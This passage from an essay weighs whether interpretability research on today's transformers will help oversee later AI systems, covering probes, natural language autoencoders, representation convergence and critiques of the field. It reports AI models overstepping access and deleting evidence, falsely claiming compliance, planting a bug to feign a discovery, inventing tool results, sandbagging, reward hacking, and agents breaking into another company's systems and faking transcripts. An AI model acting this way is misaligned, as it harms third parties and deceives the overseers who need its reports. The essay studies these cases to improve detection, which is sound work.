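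Nobody can check these figures directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed in the expected direction. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the figures, and steering it away lowered them. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered them or left them unchanged. A score based on the Jacobian lens also tended to be higher where the NLA indicated awareness. This is fairly convincing evidence that the NLA tracks something real, but it doesn't establish how much awareness a given percentage represents. On the blackmail test, the NLA showed less awareness than the model's own text, probably because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a very long response. An auditor who used only the NLA would have done worse than one who also read the transcript.

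### Incidents and ordinary mistakes

Anthropic has also used NLAs to investigate misbehaviour that nobody planted. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In another case, the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway and added a line to its work saying it hadn't. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's text contained no such reasoning.

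In both cases the actions were visible without an NLA and looked bad enough to justify an investigation. The NLA added evidence about intent, which matters because a model might delete files out of tidiness, and a developer would respond very differently to that than to a cover-up. But a language model asked to describe an activation from such a transcript might infer the obvious motive on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain.

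One experiment with a known answer makes this worry less serious. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result and didn't admit it. The NLA descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Similar signs appeared only about 1% of the time in transcripts where the model hadn't invented a result. So an NLA can sometimes distinguish invented results from real ones, at least in a small model, although the scores varied a lot between training runs.

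A model's activations can also give earlier warning of deception than its text. In a coding session that Gurnee and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to look for, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before anything in the model's text suggested deception. A monitor that reads the text might also have caught the deception, but later.

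The most discouraging result, on everyday behaviour, comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which collected thousands of unexpected responses and identified their causes by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function called randomNum did because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

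They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, and others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two main models. Using other AI models as the predictor didn't change this, nor did a night of automated search for better prompts and settings. The tools often showed both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but when the concept did cause the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated this in only 0.6% of cases.

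This is strong evidence against using these tools as a general way to explain why a model did something. Agents in the test could read activations but not change them, so the result doesn't count against steering. The test also didn't cover detecting a suspicion or aim that a model was hiding, which is the task NLAs have done best on. For an ordinary mistake, a developer can edit the prompt and run the model again, and a full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars. That approach is much less reliable when the model may recognise the rerun as a test.

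## Whether findings about today's models will hold for later ones

Most findings in the last two sections come from models that developers have already replaced or soon will. For example, Anthropic traced the Dallas circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that no one will use to run critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The case for studying transformers now therefore depends on the first half of the fifth premise, that what researchers learn will apply to later models.

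"What researchers learn" covers several different things:

- Facts about one model. A particular neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" to the output for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel.
- Regularities across models. Two research groups, using different methods on different models, both found a Texas step between Dallas and Austin.
- Methods, such as fitting a linear probe or adding a steering vector.
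- Skill, such as knowing to check whether a probe for deception is really a probe for formal writing.

It would be much worse for methods to stop working on later models than for particular findings to stop holding, because researchers can rerun a working method on the new model.

### The universality claim

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020) that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those trained for different tasks. They called this universality and presented it as deliberately speculative, comparing it to the biologist Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

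Their best example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. They found curve detectors in several image-recognition networks with different designs, and some simple features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Another recurring neuron responds where fine detail meets a smooth area, which helps a network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers hadn't expected this neuron, so they were less likely to be seeing only what they were looking for.

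Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Both examples are simple features from early layers, and almost any system that processes photographs might need them. Researchers can also easily mistake two different features for the same one, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures. Better evidence would show the same features connected by the same pattern of weights in several models. If universality were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year", but models have kept changing since then.

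Barez and colleagues separate a weak version of the claim, that models use similar procedures, from a strong version, that they also represent things in the same way. They find more support for the weak version. The Dallas results fit the weak version because Claude and Llama both use Texas as an intermediate step, but nobody has shown that the two models represent Texas in the same way.

The weak version is enough for an auditor to know what to look for, but not to reuse a tool without refitting it. Suppose a new model stores everything exactly as the old one did, but rotated by 90°. The toy probe from the previous section, with weights 2 and 1 and constant −6.5, gave the activation (3, 1) a 62% probability of coming from a prompt that mentions a test. In the new model, the same prompt produces (−1, 3), so the old probe computes 2 × (−1) + 3 − 6.5 = −5.5, which gives a probability of only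 0.4%. An auditor who relied on that result would be falsely reassured. Refitting the probe on the same labelled prompts would fix the problem.

### Whether representations converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks have different designs or when one learns from text and another from images. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

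They tested this with 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each item, the researchers listed the ten nearest neighbours according to each model and counted how many were on both lists:

score = average of (shared neighbours / 10)

If a lighthouse's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model are nine harbours and a chimney, and only two of those harbours are also among its ten nearest in the language model, the lighthouse scores 0.2. Rotating either model's representations doesn't change the score, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained on an older model would still work on a newer one.

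Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Random lists would share about 0.1 neighbours. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more tasks resembled each other more. Their main explanation is that every additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a model that can do thousands of tasks has few left.

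For one family of learning methods, they worked out what the models should converge on. These methods train a network to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. With enough data, the dot product of their vectors becomes:

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If forks and knives appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1. If each event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures would occur together as often as the matching sentences, so the picture and text networks would learn the same similarities. But thousands of pictures fit the words "a dog on a beach", and it's hard to see what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", a counterexample the paper's reviewers raised.

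Later work found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that on several common measures, long vectors look similar by chance when there are few examples. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. To correct for both problems, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and found the threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceeded:

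corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.30, the correction reduces an observed score of 0.40 to 0.14, and it sets any score below the threshold to zero. After correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on CKA, a popular measure that compares the overall arrangement of the activations. It stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. So better models are more alike in which things they place close together, but there is little evidence that the distances also match.

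Even the agreement between vision and language models about which items are neighbours is coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that among 1,024 items, a photograph of a car may be closest to some other vehicle only because nothing more similar is available. With millions of items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

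But for an auditor, it matters much more that today's language models resemble later ones than that they resemble vision models. The results are more encouraging for models of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Six language models also ranked the similarity of descriptions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models may be similar partly because companies train them on much the same internet text. A successor that learned mainly from its own experience, as Sutton recommends, might be less similar. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that convergence among models that predict the results of actions is largely unexplored.

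Two models can also represent a question similarly and answer it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model's layers at the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

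The 0.875 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because Usama and Chang used uncorrected CKA. In one of their checks, untrained networks scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The fall in the late layers is stronger evidence, since a model's vectors have the same number of dimensions in every layer, so dimension alone can't explain it. Some of the fall could come from differences in vocabulary, because the late layers prepare a specific next token and these models split text differently. If the pattern is real, tools for detecting what a model represents about its input, such as signs of a test, should carry over to later models better than explanations of how it selects its actions.

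### Transformer tools on other designs

Interpretability research has already lasted through one change of architecture. Olah and Cammarata did their early work on InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and has no attention heads. Curve detectors didn't help researchers understand language models, but the idea of looking for features and circuits carried over. Some of the researchers, including Olah, went on to study transformers at Anthropic. If Cammarata's criticism of superposition is right, a mistake also carried over, and it is part of why researchers spent years trying to untangle language models' neurons.

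The nearest rivals to the transformer for text are models such as Mamba and RWKV, which replace standard attention with a hidden state that they update at every token. To choose the verb that follows "The keys to the cabinet", a transformer can look back at "keys", while Mamba must have kept the plural in its hidden state. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have adapted steering vectors, the tuned lens and knowledge-editing methods to designs beyond the standard language transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. Steering is an obvious candidate for transfer because it only requires a vector that can be changed. Tracing a circuit is harder because a cause may pass through hundreds of updates to the hidden state before it affects the output.

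Even a modest change inside the transformer can make a standard experiment harder to interpret. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, are still transformers, but when researchers change an activation at one layer, the routers at later layers may choose different experts. It's then hard to tell whether the change itself or the new choice of experts affected the answer. The number of possible routes is also enormous. A router that picks two of eight experts has 28 options at each layer, and one that picks eight of 256 has about 400 trillion. Researchers can still study such models, and Goodfire's study of neurons used one.

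Many interpretability experiments measure how an intervention changes the next token. Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once over several rounds, so they have no single next token to measure.

A transformer could also reason without writing words if it fed its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. People could no longer read its chain of thought, so tools for reading activations would become more important. Probes should still work, because the model would still produce vectors to read. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens might do worse, since both translate vectors into vocabulary, and training would no longer require the intermediate vectors to correspond to words.

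### Three possible successors

How much carries over depends on what comes next. The table gives rough judgements for three cases.

| | Facts about one model | Regularities | Methods | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same design, a hundred times larger | Mostly lost | Mostly survive | Survive, but some cost far more | Survives |
| A transformer whose weights keep changing | Go out of date during use | Probably survive | Survive, but need constant refitting | Survives |
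| An architecture invented by AI | Lost | Depends on why models converge | Some survive | Partly survives |

In a transformer a hundred times larger, the neuron that adds "John" will be somewhere else, if it exists at all. The similarity among current language models is a good reason to expect familiar concepts to reappear, but a hundredfold increase in size is a long extrapolation. The models that Usama and Chang tested range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, which is only a factor of 48. The larger model may also have concepts that no smaller model had, and researchers can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of.

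As models grow, the compute needed to study them would rise more for some methods than for others. If depth and width increase in proportion, a hundredfold increase in parameters makes the activation vectors only about 4.6 times longer, so probes would still need little compute. A natural language autoencoder grows with the model it describes, so each description would take roughly a hundred times as much compute.

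Now suppose the model stays the same size but updates its weights every day as it works. If the direction that represents "this is a test" rotates by 5° a month, a fixed probe picks up cos 30° = 87% of the original signal after six months, half after a year and none after 18 months. The 5° rate is invented, but drift of this kind would be dangerous because the probe would keep producing confident readings as it got worse. Developers could check the probe every night against a fixed set of labelled prompts. That is easy for a concept such as French but much harder for deception, because someone first has to get the model to deceive. If each of 10,000 customers has a copy that learns separately, developers would soon have 10,000 different models to audit. These problems don't arise if the model learns only by keeping notes, because its weights don't change.

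Whether today's findings would hold for an architecture invented by AI depends on why current models resemble each other. If Huh and colleagues are right that the world and the range of tasks leave few good ways to represent things, a new design should learn many of the same concepts. If the resemblance comes mostly from shared architecture, as the high scores for untrained networks suggest, it could disappear. Researchers could still fit probes if the system computed vectors they could record, and could still steer it if they could change those vectors. Tools for attention heads would probably be useless. Knowing how to design a fair test would still help researchers, but their sense of which layers to look at might mislead them.

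Findings about transformers could apply to the first AGI but not to its successors. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from AGI to superintelligence: further scaling, a new paradigm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves itself. Scaling and groups could leave the internals of each system fairly familiar. A new paradigm would not, and self-improvement might not either.

### What a change of architecture would cost

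Christiano responded to this kind of worry in 2016 by arguing that even an AGI built on new ideas would probably reuse many existing techniques. The way models have been trained since then supports his view, because developers still adjust neural networks in many small steps and still use reinforcement learning. But interpretability also depends on what training produces, so anyone who had mapped the parts of an earlier language network had to start again when the transformer arrived.

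His answer works well for the larger transformer and fairly well for the one that keeps learning. For an AI-invented architecture, it protects general methods much better than specialised ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the architecture changes before the models that matter most. If it does, a tool for analysing attention heads keeps 10% of its value, and a better way of checking probes keeps 60%:

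attention-head tool: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73

better checks on probes: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

Even the specialised attention-head tool keeps almost three quarters of its expected value, so the possibility of a new architecture is a weak reason to stop studying transformers. But a change of architecture may also be the more dangerous case, since an AI able to invent a better design would be very capable. If safety work matters three times as much in that case, the attention-head tool keeps only 49% of its expected value, while the checks on probes keep 78%. A funder who takes AI-designed successors seriously should therefore favour methods that need only activations, and should want researchers to try them on Mamba and other designs now, while people still understand how those designs work.

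## How much understanding is needed, and whether it can come in time

Even a tool that carries over to later models has to be good enough by the time developers need it. How good it must be depends on the job. Detecting when a coding agent cheats requires much less understanding than certifying that a model has no hidden aims.

### From a complete explanation to a single signal

| What researchers have | Example | What they could do with it |
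|---|---|---|
| A complete account of the computation | Nobody has one for a language model | Rule out a hidden aim |
| A checkup with known error rates | Amodei's "brain scan", which doesn't exist yet | Lower the estimated chance of each problem it covers |
| An explanation of one behaviour | The half-translated training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies | Fix that behaviour |
| A single signal | A probe for cheating | Catch some cases while the model works |

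Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability startup Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. A developer can use these probes as an alarm without knowing how the model comes to cheat.

A complete account of how a model works would support far stronger conclusions, because people could search it for a hidden aim instead of waiting for one to affect the model's behaviour. But they would have to recognise the aim, and nobody knows what one would look like among billions of weights.

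Most of the practical disagreement is about the middle of the table. Suppose again that a developer puts the chance of a hidden aim at p = 10%. A scan detects an existing aim with probability s, and gives a false alarm for 1% of models that have none. Then:

chance after a clean scan = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 0.99(1 − p)]

chance after an alarm = ps / [ps + 0.01(1 − p)]

| Share of hidden aims the scan detects (s) | Chance after a clean scan | Chance after an alarm |
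|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 69% |

A scan that finds only one hidden aim in five is nearly useless for showing that a model has none, but a detection is still cause for alarm. Nanda makes the same point in a remark quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026). He is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

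An alarm is this informative only because false alarms are rare. If the weakest scan flagged 20% of harmless models, an alarm would leave the estimate at its starting value of 10%. Nobody knows s for real hidden aims, because nobody has a collection of models that developed them naturally. Researchers have to estimate s from planted flaws, which may be easier to find.

### Amodei's timetable

In April 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years, or by some time between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, such AI could arrive three to nine years before there is a reliable way to diagnose its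 problems.

To narrow the gap, Amodei wanted more people to join the field, especially neuroscientists, and more investment from other AI companies. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, but not to require the tests themselves, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require. He also supported restricting exports of AI chips to China. If this gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even two years would not close a three-year gap, but Amodei thought each advance would let people find more problems, even if the full scan wasn't ready.

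Anthropic also set itself the nearer goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". A scan could arguably meet that goal by detecting problems such as flattery, weak arithmetic and known tricks for getting past safeguards, yet still miss deliberate deception, the problem people most need it to detect.

The evidence up to December 2026 doesn't suggest that Anthropic is close to the goal. Its researchers don't consider the Jacobian lens sufficient for monitoring, and natural language autoencoders didn't significantly help agents find more of a model's individual bad habits. Anthropic will probably miss the goal, although the field is moving fast enough that this could change within a year.

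### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that complete reverse engineering was no longer its main goal. Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained that AI progress had created new opportunities and problems, and that near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. The field had produced some useful safety applications, but all relied on very incomplete understanding.

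The team also blamed its own way of measuring progress. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful, but nobody knew how useful a somewhat smaller error would be. The researchers learned far more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

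Nanda, Smith and colleagues now start from a real goal, such as alignment tests that developers can trust, and choose a "proxy task" with a measurable result, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in a particular model. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress towards the real goal. They advise trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and inventing new ones only when those fail. They also allow work driven by curiosity, with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether the insight is useful.

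A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the need for such research, whereas DeepMind's team had focused on what reverse engineering failed to deliver. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to find out why and explain it to the public. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so developing monitors that read activations has become more urgent.

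However, the need for understanding doesn't guarantee that the tools can provide it. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its context drove its decision. The tools have so far done poorly at revealing the influence of context. In the study of unexpected responses by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, none of the tools helped an agent predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

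Both laboratories still do basic research. Anthropic studies how models think and generalise, and DeepMind's team said it couldn't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time. The two decisions are good evidence that people who know the methods well don't expect a complete account soon, but much weaker evidence that one is impossible.

### Explaining a complex system by its parts

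In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think the ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was a mistake from the start. They argue that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the whole has properties that no part has. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed.

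They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind has to leave out some of what a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If the explanation captured everything the model did, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Short explanations will tend to leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

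This is a strong argument against expecting one short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a single behaviour, since a sentence about half-translated training examples was enough to explain the Russian replies. The comparison with the driver is also limited, because researchers can rerun a model with one detail changed as often as they like, while nobody can put the same driver back in the same car park with one tree removed.

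Hendrycks and Hiscott then cite two earlier studies. A 2021 study found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used a different set of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components in Chinchilla that seemed to carry out one task, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on a decade of effort as "roughly nonexistent" and want fewer resources to go into this research.

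That verdict was harsh in May 2025, and the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have since made it out of date. But the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, representation engineering, also involves looking inside models. It finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. Probes and steering vectors are tools of this kind. Someone could agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott about circuits and still accept the fourth premise, that researchers can read the internals well enough to be useful.

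### Systems without a shortcut

A more theoretical objection is that a large network may be computationally irreducible. The physicist Stephen Wolfram uses this term for a process whose result nobody can work out much faster than by running it. His best-known example is Rule 30, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1:

new cell = left neighbour XOR (cell OR right neighbour)

XOR means one or the other but not both. Starting from a single 1 among zeros, the first four rows are:

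1

111

11001

1101111

The middle column of Rule 30, a simple cellular automaton, begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectures that there is no shortcut for computing its later entries. If a simple rule can be this unpredictable, understanding every part of a language model might not be enough to predict what it will do.

But some facts about Rule 30 are easy to predict. The pattern can spread by only one cell on each side at each step, so after a million steps every cell more than a million places from the start is still 0. A safety guarantee could likewise describe a limit on what a system can do, without predicting each action. Nobody knows whether "this model never deceives its developers" is easy to predict, like the edge of the pattern, or hard, like the middle column.

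If a model's computation is irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what it will do is to run it, certifying all of its future behaviour would be much harder. Irreducibility would hardly affect a monitor that raises an alarm, because the monitor can read the activations while the model runs and doesn't need to predict them in advance.

### Thinking that happens outside the model

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, raised two further objections in 2023. The first is that much of an agent's thinking happens in its environment. An agent may write half a plan in a file, run a program to work out the rest, and get advice from another agent, so someone who perfectly understood one pass through the network would still not have seen the plan.

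In one such incident, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board.

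When an agent thinks in its environment, for example by writing down a plan, it leaves records that people can read. These records affect what the agent does next only through its activations, so a probe could respond when the agent reads the plan and starts to act on it. The objection is therefore more serious for circuit tracing than for monitoring. Most methods for tracing circuits study one pass through the network at a time, but an agent's work can involve many thousands of passes, with a randomly drawn token between each pass and the next.

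The records may also be unreliable. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and METR found small successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Yet Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report, and the investigators could not even query the main model involved. Interpretability may be missing partly because the tools aren't ready. DeepMind's team wrote in 2025 that most interpretability tools struggled with large models acting as agents in complex environments.

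### Whether the knowledge makes AI more capable

Leahy also objects that understanding models helps people build stronger ones. Using interpretability for safety is hard to separate from using it to improve capability. If Goodfire's probe catches an agent cheating during training, the developer can stop rewarding the cheating. The agent then learns to do the task, which makes it both safer and more capable. Amodei said Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations. The law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, for example, which keeps opaque models out of that market.

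Whether the research helps depends on how much it speeds up interpretability and how much it speeds up AI development. Suppose powerful AI is 4 years away, and a reliable scan needs 8 years of work at the current pace. A research programme that made AI development 2% faster and interpretability 20% faster would shorten these times to 3.9 and 6.7 years, reducing the gap from 4 years to under 3. If it made AI development 20% faster and interpretability 10% faster, the gap would stay almost the same and AI would arrive eight months earlier.

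Nobody has measured either percentage. Most algorithmic progress seems to come from many small improvements that didn't require anyone to understand a circuit, and the objection is weaker if AI companies have these other ways to improve their models. The objection could become more serious if interpretability succeeds, because a complete account of how a model reasons would be very valuable to anyone building a better one.

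### One layer among several

Nanda thinks no foreseeable method will reliably detect deception in very advanced AI. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with him for 80,000 Hours, writes that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and that Nanda sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. Today's methods depend on regularities that a superintelligent model might not have, such as concepts corresponding to directions in the activations.

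Nanda still wants the work to continue. Henry quotes him as saying that helping with the systems that come before superintelligence "would be enough to justify investment". Nanda recommends using interpretability alongside other safeguards, where even a fairly weak tool can help a lot if it catches cases the others miss. Suppose a monitor that reads an agent's text misses 20% of serious misbehaviour, and a probe misses 50%. If their misses are independent, 10% gets past both, half of what the monitor misses alone. But if the probe detects only cases that the monitor also detects, it adds nothing.

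Adding a layer can make things worse if people trust it too much. In the earlier calculation, the scan finds half of all hidden aims, and a model that passes it still has a 5.3% chance of having one. A company that believed the scan found 95% of them would estimate the chance at 0.6%, about nine times too low, and might give the model access to systems it would otherwise have withheld.

People have trusted misleading tools before. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision, and they often look convincing. But Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 study that replaced whole layers of a network with random values and found that the maps barely changed, which means they weren't showing what the network had learned. *EIS XIII*, a 2024 critique of Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, argues that the work relied on hand-picked demonstrations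 and oversold the autoencoders' value for safety.

The remedy is to measure how often a tool misses flaws, preferably using flaws planted by someone other than its inventors, and to publish the result. A company should also decide in advance which other checks it will keep when a scan finds no problems. Otherwise, the scan could gradually replace the checks it was supposed to supplement because it looks more scientific.

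### The case for staying ambitious

One critic of the pragmatic turn replied to Nanda, Smith and colleagues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they developed them. A field that funds only work with a clear use within ten years might never make discoveries of that size. Another participant answered that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps, which can reduce the risk substantially without solving the whole problem.

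*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific complaint: research on internals takes a lot of resources, yet pragmatists compare it with methods that never look inside the model. Projects then survive only if they beat those methods on a score, whether or not they help anyone understand anything. The paper's example of a tool that fails is natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

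This criticism is too harsh on sparse autoencoders, which have helped in real investigations. It is right that pursuing a score can displace understanding. But DeepMind's team spent much of a year improving a number that meant very little, and comparison with simpler methods exposed the problem. Some ambitious work has also proved useful in unexpected ways. Sparse autoencoders came from attempts to decompose whole models and then helped with the audit of Sonnet 4.5.

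Another reason to keep some people working on the ambitious goal is that developers may someday need to show that a very capable model has no hidden aim, and partial alarms won't be enough for that, judging by the figures for clean scans. Cammarata thinks the goal is much more achievable than the field assumed, because most neurons can be studied directly and AI agents can run the experiments. Even if he is too optimistic, a small chance of a tool that can rule out problems may be worth more than another slightly better probe.

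### Letting AI do the research

Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 neurons in its feedforward layers. If studying each one took ten minutes, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 38 years. A thousand AI agents working around the clock would need a little over three days. Because automation could save this much time, some researchers are hopeful about projects that recently seemed absurd.

Interactions between neurons are much harder to study. The same neurons form about 106 billion pairs, and at ten minutes per pair the thousand agents would need around 2,000 years. Most pairs don't matter, but the agents would have to work out which ones do. Faster labour helps much more with listing a model's parts than with explaining how they combine.

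A more ambitious plan is to train a model specifically to understand other models. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, sets out how Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI oversight, hopes to do it. Suppose a developer asks when a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs badly. The assistant turns this into a short program:

1. Generate 20 tasks of a certain kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
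2. Have the model do each task twice, once with a label saying that it is a safety evaluation.
3. Have another AI rate the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. Check whether the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

The assistant then looks for kinds of task where the answer is yes. Other programs could steer the model, retrain it or read its activations. Transluce wants to train the assistant on a huge number of such programs by having it predict some of their outputs from the others. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because running a program shows its actual output.

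That guarantees the program's output is correct, but the program may test for the wrong thing. If a model recognises tests without the label, it will sandbag with or without it, and the difference will be zero. Chance can also produce false examples. If ratings for the same task vary with a standard deviation of about 3 points between attempts, an honest model will show a drop of more than 1.5 points about 6% of the time. An assistant that searches through 1,000 kinds of task will then find around 60 false examples. The plan has a person rerun the code to check, and one fresh run would leave only three or four of them.

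Automated researchers can also mislead people. Both models in Epoch AI's test of AI research overstated their results, and an agent that did the same when explaining neurons could produce thousands of convincing but misleading labels. If people suspect that advanced models have hidden aims, they can't rely on those models to check each other, and may have to use weaker models that they have more reason to trust.

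Automating research doesn't guarantee that interpretability will be ready in time, because AI also speeds up AI development. In the earlier example, powerful AI was 4 years away and a reliable scan was 8 years away. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, those times become 2 and 4 years, and the scan still comes too late. For the scan to come first, AI would have to speed up interpretability more than twice as much as it speeds up AI development.

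The pragmatic approach may gain more from automation than the ambitious one, unless somebody finds a good way to score understanding. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic was on well-specified tasks, and "understand this model" is not well specified in the way that a proxy task such as "find the planted flaw" is.

### What one more researcher would add

Henry argues that interpretability research makes sense whatever the odds of catastrophe, and that the odds should affect only how much people spend on it. But calling it a priority is a claim about how much to spend. Better security and more realistic tests also make sense at any odds, so to be a priority, interpretability has to add more than they would.

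Better understanding of the model's internals probably wouldn't have helped in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that monitor wasn't running. Switching it on would have done more good than a year's work on circuits. In many failures, an adequate safeguard already exists but nobody has applied it.

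Interpretability is most useful when the other methods all fail at once, such as when a model recognises its tests and also leaves its reasons out of its chain of thought. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that unwritten reasoning is a growing problem. Developers could train models to keep their reasoning readable, and a funder should compare that option with probes before paying for either. Such training would be cheaper if it worked, but people would still need a way to check that the written reasoning was the real reasoning.

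The answer also depends on how many people are already doing the work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100–200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering models, while Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* estimates 30–60 for a mixed group of alternative approaches, including pragmatic ones. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable, and the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, then one more person adds benefit in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number already there. Using the middle of each range, that is 1/150 for reverse engineering and 1/45 for the alternatives, so a newcomer adds more than three times as much to the smaller group. The estimates are rough and the boundary between the groups is blurred, but they illustrate that a problem's importance doesn't by itself determine how much another researcher would add.

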